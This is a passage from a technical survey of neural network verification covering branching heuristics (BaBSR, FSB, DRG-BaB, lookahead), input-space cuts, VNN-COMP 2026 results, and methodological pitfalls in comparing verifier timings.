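Splitting a neuron removes its own relaxation error, but it also narrows the ranges of later neurons, which makes their triangles thinner. Henriksen and Lomuscio improved the score by adding an estimate of this indirect effect. On a two-layer digit classifier, the verifier solved 75 queries with or without the addition, but the addition cut the mean number of branches from 174,040 to 8,643 and the time from 429.9 to 31.6 seconds.

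### DRG-BaB and the spurious counterexample

BaBSR and FSB score a split by its effect on a whole subproblem. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) argue that the choice of split should depend on the particular point where the proof failed. Their method, DRG-BaB, runs inside α,β-CROWN.

The verifier obtains a candidate counterexample with little extra computation. Bound propagation produces a linear function w·x + b that lies below the margin everywhere on the input box. To minimise this function, the verifier sets each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is negative and to its lower limit otherwise. If the minimum is negative, the verifier tests the resulting point x* on the real network.

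If x* is spurious, the verifier measures how far the relaxation is from the truth there. Let A be the neuron's coefficient in the bound on the margin and z* the neuron's sum at x*. The score, which uses what the paper calls the directional relaxation gap, is

```
score = |A| × (upper line at z* − ReLU(z*))     if A < 0
score = 0                                       otherwise
```

The score ignores neurons with a positive coefficient because α,β-CROWN can already reduce their relaxation error by optimising the slope of the line below the ReLU. Neurons with a negative coefficient use the line above the ReLU instead. That line is fixed once l and u are known, so only a split can reduce their error.

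On the original two-neuron network, the margin for "y is below 2.5" is 2.5 − y. Replacing each ReLU with its upper line gives the lower bound 0.5 − x1. Its coefficients are −1 for x1 and 0 for x2, so x* = (1, −1). The real output there is 2, so the counterexample is spurious. Both neurons have A = −1. Neuron 1 has z* = 0, where its upper line is at 1 and the ReLU is at 0, so it scores 1. Neuron 2 has z* = 2, where the line and the ReLU are equal, so it scores 0. DRG-BaB splits on neuron 1, while BaBSR scores the two neurons equally. The choice doesn't matter on this network because, by symmetry, splitting on either neuron first gives a five-node proof. In the three-neuron version, x* has x3 = 1, and neuron 3 also scores 0.

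The paper motivates the score with two neurons of equal weight. One has the range [−2, 18] and z* = 8, which gives a gap of 1, and the other has the range [−4, 4] and z* = 0, which gives a gap of 2. A rule that prefers wide ranges would wrongly pick the first. BaBSR does not rank neurons by width, however. Without biases, it would score them 1.8 and 2 and pick the second, as DRG-BaB does, so the example does not support choosing DRG-BaB over BaBSR.

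Li and colleagues call their method a CEGAR loop because it uses each spurious counterexample to decide what to make exact. The name is fair, but the method is also ordinary branch and bound with a new splitting rule. It keeps the halves it has already proved, whereas CEGAR tools that merge neurons verify a new network from scratch after each refinement. It also computes new scores at every node, while the NeVer2 experiment, in which counterexamples did not help, ranked the neurons only once.

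The results vary a great deal between networks:

| Network | BaBSR: mean branches / time | DRG-BaB: mean branches / time | FSB: mean branches / time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 / 9.8 s | 8 / 7.1 s | 6 / 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 / 25.2 s | 52,884 / 30.9 s | 19,768 / 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 / 40.7 s | 48,757 / 29.4 s | 34,936 / 26.1 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 / 8.5 s | 996 / 9.6 s | 651 / 8.4 s |

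The drop in mean branches from 1,699 to 8 on the deep network comes almost entirely from a few queries that were hard for BaBSR, since the median was 1 branch for BaBSR and 0 for DRG-BaB. On the wide network, DRG-BaB has the hard outliers. It was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of queries, but its mean time was longer and it timed out on 4% of queries instead of 3%. Outliers also dominate on the base network, where the median for DRG-BaB was only 50 branches.

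Li and colleagues treat FSB as a reference for the quality of splits, not as a direct competitor, because it simulates splits, which takes more time and memory. But FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and had the shortest mean time on three. DRG-BaB had a shorter mean time only on the deep network, and that lead may not come from the splits. The median query there needed no branches with either rule, so the choice of rule should not have affected its time, yet the median times were 7.0 and 10.3 seconds.

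The ablations only partly support the idea that the counterexample is what helps. When Li and colleagues measured the gaps at the centre of the input box instead of at x*, the mean number of branches on the deep network rose only from 8 to 11, so nearly all of the improvement over BaBSR on that network is possible without a counterexample. The counterexample mattered more on the wide network, where the mean was 52,884 branches using x* and 79,847 using the centre. Ignoring the lower line made a larger difference. On the base-network queries that both versions solved, a score that counted both lines needed 43,855 branches on average, while the one-sided score needed 578.

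The bounding method may matter more than any of these rules. FSB averaged 1,702 subproblems on the deep network in 2021, and 6 when run inside α,β-CROWN in 2026. The networks' names suggest that the queries are the same. If so, most of the reduction comes from better bounds.

### Looking two splits ahead

FSB's simulation can miss a good split because it stops after one level. In the three-neuron example, splitting on any one neuron leaves a worse half with a bound of 3.1, so the simulation alone gives no basis for choosing between them. FSB's shortlist would, however, exclude neuron 3 beforehand. Simulating a second level would show a difference, because splitting on neurons 1 and 2 brings every part down to 2.1 or less, while splitting on neurons 3 and 1 leaves a part at 3.1.

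*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a general method based on this idea, with FSB as the special case of depth 1. Their version simulates two levels for each candidate. With ten candidates, one decision takes up to 60 rounds of bound propagation, so they use the method only near the top of the tree, where a bad split does the most damage. Below that, the verifier uses its usual rule.

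Marabou scores a split by how many other neurons each half settles. If the halves settle *a* and *b* neurons, the score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that settles five neurons in each half scores 2.3, while one that settles nine in one half and one in the other scores 0.8. The formula favours balanced splits because a half that settles few neurons will need a large subtree.

On the NAP benchmark, whose input sets are defined by neuron activation patterns, lookahead raised the number of queries that Marabou solved with BaBSR from 30 to 47. The paper's figure of up to 57% more solved instances comes from this result. The gain depends heavily on the settings. Marabou solved 47 queries with lookahead on the top five levels, but only 36 with lookahead on the top one, four, six or eight. (The table labels this number "lookahead depth", but its five-level row matches the main result, which simulated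 two levels.) Across four digit-recognition architectures, three with 256 neurons per layer and one smaller, the total rose only from 1,082 to 1,101 out of 2,000.

Davis and colleagues compared lookahead with FSB in α,β-CROWN on image classifiers. On true properties that needed branching, the average speed-up was between 15% and 24%, and lookahead solved 413 queries to FSB's 411. Because α,β-CROWN already used one-level lookahead, this comparison gives a fairer estimate of what the second level adds. The paper reports no node counts, so it is unclear whether the trees became smaller.

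The simulated splits can also yield lemmas, which are facts that hold throughout the query. For example, the triangle relaxation leaves the extra neuron ReLU(y − 2.5) undecided, but simulating splits on neurons 1 and 2 shows that it is inactive on every part, so the verifier never has to split on it.

These lemmas account for the whole gain on the NN4Sys benchmark, which consists of networks used in computer systems. With BaBSR alone, Marabou solved 80 queries in 127.1 seconds on average. Lookahead with the lemmas cut this to 114.9 seconds, but lookahead without them raised it to 147.6 seconds, so the new splits by themselves made the verifier slower.

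The bounds in α,β-CROWN can become looser after a split, but this does not make the lemmas unsound. A looser bound is still valid, and a neuron that is inactive on both halves is inactive on the whole. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) proves that combining the bounds in this way is sound, and uses lemmas in both verifiers. Davis and colleagues left the lemmas out of α,β-CROWN because they say the looser bounds make them unsound.

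Davis and Wu drop the choice of split and use lookahead only to find lemmas. They fix each undecided neuron in each of its two states in turn and run a quick analysis. If one state is impossible, the neuron must always be in the other. If a state forces another neuron into a particular state, the verifier records that implication. A SAT solver uses these facts to reject subproblems and to shorten the conflicts that the verifier learns during the search.

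On ACAS Xu, using the lemmas raised the number of true properties that Marabou proved from 99 to 124. The average number of nodes per proof fell from 1,724 to 795, and the time fell from 142 to 76 seconds. Marabou found 24 counterexamples with or without the lemmas, but the average search for one grew from 503 nodes to 994. On a set of language-processing networks, it found 21 fewer counterexamples with the lemmas. Davis and Wu attribute this loss to a change in the order of visits, so a method that makes proofs smaller can still delay a counterexample.

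### Cutting the input space at an angle

Splitting on inputs never proves "y is at most 2" on the two-neuron network, because it leaves neuron 2 undecided at the corner (1, 1). Cutting along the diagonal where neuron 2 changes state avoids this. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) presents DCut, a verifier that makes such cuts.

One example is a network that computes the larger of two inputs as x + ReLU(y − x), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The first analysis gives an upper bound of 1.5, and horizontal and vertical cuts never bring it down to 1. DCut cuts along y = x. The output is then y on one side and x on the other, so a single split proves the bound of 1.

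A neuron in a deeper layer has no straight boundary in the input space, but DCut has linear bounds on its sum. If the sum lies between x1 − 0.2 and x1 + 0.2, the neuron is active where x1 ≥ 0.2 and inactive where x1 ≤ −0.2. The strip in between becomes a third subproblem, where the neuron is still undecided. In effect, DCut splits neurons by cutting the input space. It rotates the coordinates so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, which lets a fast interval analysis use the cut. It then finds the limits of the new region by solving small linear programs whose only variables are the inputs. DCut is not guaranteed to terminate.

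Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that cuts one input range at a time, on ACAS Xu. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.5% of cases. In one case it proved the property with 17,532 verified subproblems, while ReluVal needed 621,592, and in another it needed 64 to ReluVal's 33,000. However, DCut was faster in only 11.6% of cases, which Hjort and Rezine attribute to the linear programs. DCut also uses a tighter relaxation, taken from ReluVal's successor Neurify, and keeps neuron bounds from earlier analyses, so the experiment does not show how much of the reduction in subproblems comes from the angle of the cuts.

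### When fewer nodes mean less time

According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, the ideal split minimises the total time spent on bounding, and the number of subproblems often approximates that time well. The experiments support this approximation only when the time per node stays about the same. In the table below, a time factor below 1 means the verifier became slower. The second, third and fourth rows come from further tests in the 2021 FSB paper, all on its deep network.

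| Change | Nodes fell by a factor of | Time fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSR's rule to FSB, deep network, 2021 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| BaBSR's rule to a variant that favours balanced splits | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Fast approximate bounds to exact linear programs | 21 | 0.26 |
| Neuron ranges computed once to ranges updated after every split | 1.1 | 0.64 |
| Adding the indirect effect in DeepSplit, 2021 | 20 | 13.6 |
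| BaBSR to DRG-BaB, deep network, 2026 | 212 | 1.4 |
| Adding lemmas to α,β-CROWN, CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv network, 2026 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

If a change cuts the number of nodes by a factor of k, each node can take up to k times as long before the verifier becomes slower overall. FSB and DeepSplit stayed well within that limit. Exact linear programs exceeded it because they made each node take about 81 times as long. The balanced variant of BaBSR tended to split neurons in earlier layers, which forced the verifier to recompute the ranges of more neurons.

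DRG-BaB saved little time for a different reason. The median query on the deep network needed no branches and still took seven seconds, so most of the running time did not come from branching. Batching on a graphics processor further weakens the link between the number of subproblems and the running time, since bounding 30 subproblems may take about as long as bounding 60 if 60 fit in one batch.

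A better visiting order has no such trade-off when the verifier examines one node at a time. The bound calls stay the same, so when the property is false, the search saves the full time of every call it avoids.

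## What timing comparisons can show

Fewer bound calls are evidence for a search order only if the rest of the verifier stays the same. Almost everything else changes between two tools. For example, α,β-CROWN and nnenum differ in their bounds, attacks, splitting rules, visiting orders, numerical libraries and hardware, so the gap between their running times combines the effects of all these differences.

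Tools with the same design can perform very differently. n2v reimplements the MATLAB tool NNV in Python, and both tools use star sets and come from much the same group. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that NNV solved 177 of 186 ACAS Xu queries and n2v solved 118. On a digit classifier with realistically distorted inputs, n2v solved all 72 queries and NNV solved 57. A gap between two unrelated tools is therefore weak evidence about their search strategies.

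### How the competition works

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the limits, which should total at most six hours. For ACAS Xu in 2026, that allowed 116 seconds per instance. The organisers run every tool themselves, on the machine its team chose from a set of equally priced ones.

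In VNN-COMP, a correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points, so one error cancels fifteen correct answers. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, describe dropping the bonus for fast answers, and it has not returned. Without it, the ranking counts correct answers within the time limit and subtracts penalties, so it is not really a timing comparison.

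Since 2024, there have been two tracks. The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the teams voted for, and the extended track contains the rest.

### The 2026 results

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, so the maximum score was 2,400. These are the leading tools, the star-set tools and two others that bear on search order:

| Place | Tool | Main methods | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
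|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | bound propagation, branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, branch and bound | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | SAT-style search with abstraction | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
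| 8 | n2v | star sets | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | attack, then bounds without splitting | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | branch and bound with ordered search | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | star sets | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound, as the best tools did in 2025. Tools that rely mainly on star sets came fifth, eighth and eleventh of thirteen. Vibecheck, which came second, includes star sets along with several other methods. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

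nnenum's rank says little about star sets as a search method. It had no result at all on 12 of the 24 benchmarks, but it solved every instance on two of the others. On ACAS Xu, where it was the only tool to verify everything in the 2020 competition, it solved 183 of 186 instances in 2026. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved all 186.

ACT is the most relevant entry for search order because its design draws on both ABONN's Monte Carlo tree search and Oliva. It placed tenth, but it had results on only 11 benchmarks, and penalties reduced its score on one of them to zero, so its rank is not evidence against those search orders.

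Penalties also changed the ranking near the top. On safeNLP, a set of 1,080 sentence-classification instances, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers but incurred 86 penalties, so it scored zero. Without its penalties on safeNLP and one other benchmark, NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,866 in total and finished ahead of PyRAT.

### How many instances depend on the order

With the bounds and splits fixed, visiting order can change the number of bound calls only when the property is false. An average speed-up therefore depends on the share of false properties in the test set. Suppose a baseline takes 100 seconds on every query, and a new order cuts this to 20 seconds on false properties and changes nothing on true ones. The same order would then produce different average speed-ups on different benchmarks. On safeNLP, where 61% of properties are false, the mean time would fall by a factor of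 1.96. On the solved instances of the CORA image benchmark, where 84% are false, it would fall by a factor of 3.0. On NN4Sys, where every property is true, it would not change.

SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen submitted as a deliberately basic baseline, gives a rough idea of how many false properties an attack disproves before any branching. It runs projected gradient descent, then bounds the whole query without splitting it. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but produced only 27% as many proofs as α,β-CROWN did.

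The remaining gap is 175 counterexamples, about 5% of the instances in the regular track. Of these, 95 come from six benchmarks on which SuperSimple had no results, so its attack may never have run properly there. Another 45 of the remaining 80 come from SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples where standard attacks would miss them. The competition is a good test of whole verifiers, but it contains very few natural instances that could distinguish one visiting order from another.

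### Time limits and commonly solved instances

When a tool reaches the time limit, its true running time is unknown. Many papers deal with this by averaging only over the instances that both tools solved, which can reward the weaker tool. Take five queries with a limit of 100 seconds:

| Query | Tool A (s) | Tool B (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | timeout | 40 |
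| 5 | timeout | 60 |

Tool B solves all five queries, while tool A solves the first three and times out on the other two. On the three queries both tools solve, A averages 4 seconds and B averages 10, so A is 2.5 times faster. If each timeout counts as 100 seconds, A's mean over all five queries is 42.4 seconds and B's is 26. A depth-first search that picks good branches on three queries and gets stuck on two would behave like tool A.

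CEGAR-NN's 2019 robustness results, for instance, look far better than plain Marabou's on the queries both solved, although Marabou solved more queries overall.

Counting each timeout as the full time limit is better, but the choice of limit can still decide which tool looks faster. With a limit of 20 seconds, both tools solve three queries, and the means become 10.4 seconds for A and 14 for B. A limit also caps the measured speed-up. If the baseline stops at 1,000 seconds and the new method takes 10, the true speed-up is at least 100 times and could be far higher.

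A cactus plot avoids most of this. It shows how many instances each tool solves within each time limit, so the reader can see where the curves cross. Ladner and colleagues provide one for every benchmark. The plot does not show whether two tools solved the same instances, so it should accompany a query-by-query comparison.

On easy queries, much of the running time may be unrelated to search. In 2026, NeuralSAT took between 11.1 and 11.5 seconds on each of the first fifteen ACAS Xu instances, while nnenum took between 1 and 11 seconds. NeuralSAT probably spent nearly all of that time on fixed preparation, so a ratio of the two tools' times on such instances would mostly compare their start-up routines.

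### The choice of benchmarks

A small or selective set of queries can reverse a result. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, groups benchmarks by the layer types and operations that each verifier supports. (NNV in the title means neural network verification, not the tool.) Without this grouping, an overall ranking mixes which networks a tool can load with how well it verifies them. nnenum's 2026 score shows how much the range of networks a tool can load can affect its score.

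The chapter also finds that the best verifiers complement one another, and none consistently beats the rest. In the 2022 competition's category for fully connected networks, nnenum and PeregriNN both did well, but each solved many instances that the other did not.

The chapter compares tools by marginal contribution and Shapley value as well as by solved instances and running time. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of instances that a group of tools would no longer solve without it. The Shapley value averages what the tool adds over every order in which the tools could join the group. When the group is scored by the number of instances it solves, this divides the credit for each instance equally among the tools that solve it.

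For example, suppose that tool A solves instances 1 to 8, B solves 1 to 7, and C solves only 1, 9 and 10. C solves the fewest instances but has the largest marginal contribution, at 2, compared with 1 for A and 0 for B. The Shapley values are 4.33 for A, 3.33 for B and 2.33 for C. A developer who can run two tools would solve the most instances with A and C, although B solves more than twice as many as C.

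When two search orders each do better on different problems, it may help to run both in parallel. Such results also mean that an evaluation on one family of networks cannot establish that an order is better in general.

Timing comparisons also depend on who builds the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. For its CIFAR-100 benchmark, the team removed instances that basic bound propagation could verify. This makes the set harder but also shifts it towards queries that need splitting. Such filtering is reasonable as long as everyone knows about it.

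Selecting queries by one tool's running time is riskier, since a tool looks worse on queries chosen because it was slow on them. Kaulen chose the 60 instances of the Challenging Certified Training benchmark this way, using α,β-CROWN's times. α,β-CROWN had timed out after 1,000 seconds on 18 of them. It still solved the most instances in the competition, 38 of 60, and its lead is more convincing because the selection worked against it. The Oliva evaluation instead put its baseline, the queue, at a disadvantage by keeping only queries on which the queue had to split.

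### Wrong verdicts and rounding errors

An unsound verifier can look fast because it discards subproblems it should have kept splitting. The competition catches such an error only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and otherwise the wrong proof earns full marks.

On the vision-transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while no other tool proved more than 123. Search order alone could hardly explain such a gap on true properties. ACT may have much better bounds for these networks, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The benchmark's proposers had removed the instances for which a strong gradient attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. Marabou came second in the 2023 competition, but Brix and colleagues note that the α,β-CROWN team found the competition version to be unsound on the same type of network,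 because the solver Gurobi could report that no counterexample existed when one was expected.

A tool also incurs a penalty if it reports a violation without a valid counterexample, so penalties are not always evidence of unsoundness either. Agate, another 2026 entrant, received 955 penalties and scored zero because a last-minute bug, unrelated to its search, corrupted its counterexamples.

Rounding can make the verdict itself ambiguous. Consider a network that computes

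y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000, with x in [0, 1].

In exact arithmetic, y equals x and can reach 1. In single precision, the representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect and y is always 0. So the property "y is below 0.5" is false for the mathematical function but true for the program that runs. The extreme weights in this example make the effect obvious, but small rounding errors near a decision boundary can also change the answer.

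*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers scored the results twice, once requiring an exact violation and once allowing an error of 10⁻⁶. NNV came fifth and nnenum sixth under the exact rule, and they swapped places under the tolerant one. With the tolerance, some near-violations counted as counterexamples and contradicted other tools' proofs, and NNV's penalties rose from 0 to 19.

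In 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If its output violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise another tool's proof. Two tools could therefore both earn points for contradictory answers. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, the organisers must have accepted both verdicts on at least one instance, presumably under this rule.

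Researchers comparing search orders should check every counterexample in one fixed environment and exclude queries whose verdict depends on rounding. Proofs are harder to check than counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### An experiment that isolates search order

The experiment needs a single code base in which only the rule for choosing the next subproblem changes. For the order-independence argument to apply, the bounding method must not change settings over time, the splitting rule must depend only on the current subproblem, and reuse of conflicts and cutting planes should be off at first.

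The orders to compare are a stack, a queue, worst bound first, the ABONN and Oliva scores, and a random choice among the open subproblems. The random order is an important control because a score that cannot beat it contains no useful information about where violations lie. The stack should also run several times with the two halves of each split in random order, so that one lucky sequence does not decide the result. The ABONN and Oliva evaluations already include a comparison with a queue that keeps the bounds and splits fixed, so adding a stack and a random order would take little work.

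A gradient attack should first remove the easy violations, as in the test suggested for Oliva's queries. Results for true and false properties should then go in separate tables. On true properties, all orders must make the same number of bound calls, so any difference points to a time-dependent setting or a bug. The orders can then be compared only on time per call and peak memory.

On false properties, the main measure should be the number of bound calls before the first real counterexample. A limit on calls is better than a limit in seconds because it does not depend on the machine. The results should include every query, solved or not, and there should be enough queries to tell a real difference from chance. With 20 queries and no ties, one order has to win on at least 15 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a sign test.

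The competition shows that suitable false properties are scarce. SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, which encodes logical formulas with known answers, include violations that attacks often miss, but both benchmarks are synthetic. For trained classifiers, researchers could search for hard violations between the largest radius that a verifier can prove and the smallest at which an attack succeeds, since any that exist must lie in that gap.

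The experiment should be run once with one subproblem at a time and once with large batches, because batching changes the order in which the verifier visits subproblems. Repeating it with two splitting rules would show whether a good order still helps when the splits are good. CEGAR and EGO need a looser version of the experiment, since they change which bound calls the verifier makes. They can still share bounding code, and the number of calls and the time they take can be recorded separately for failed and successful calls.
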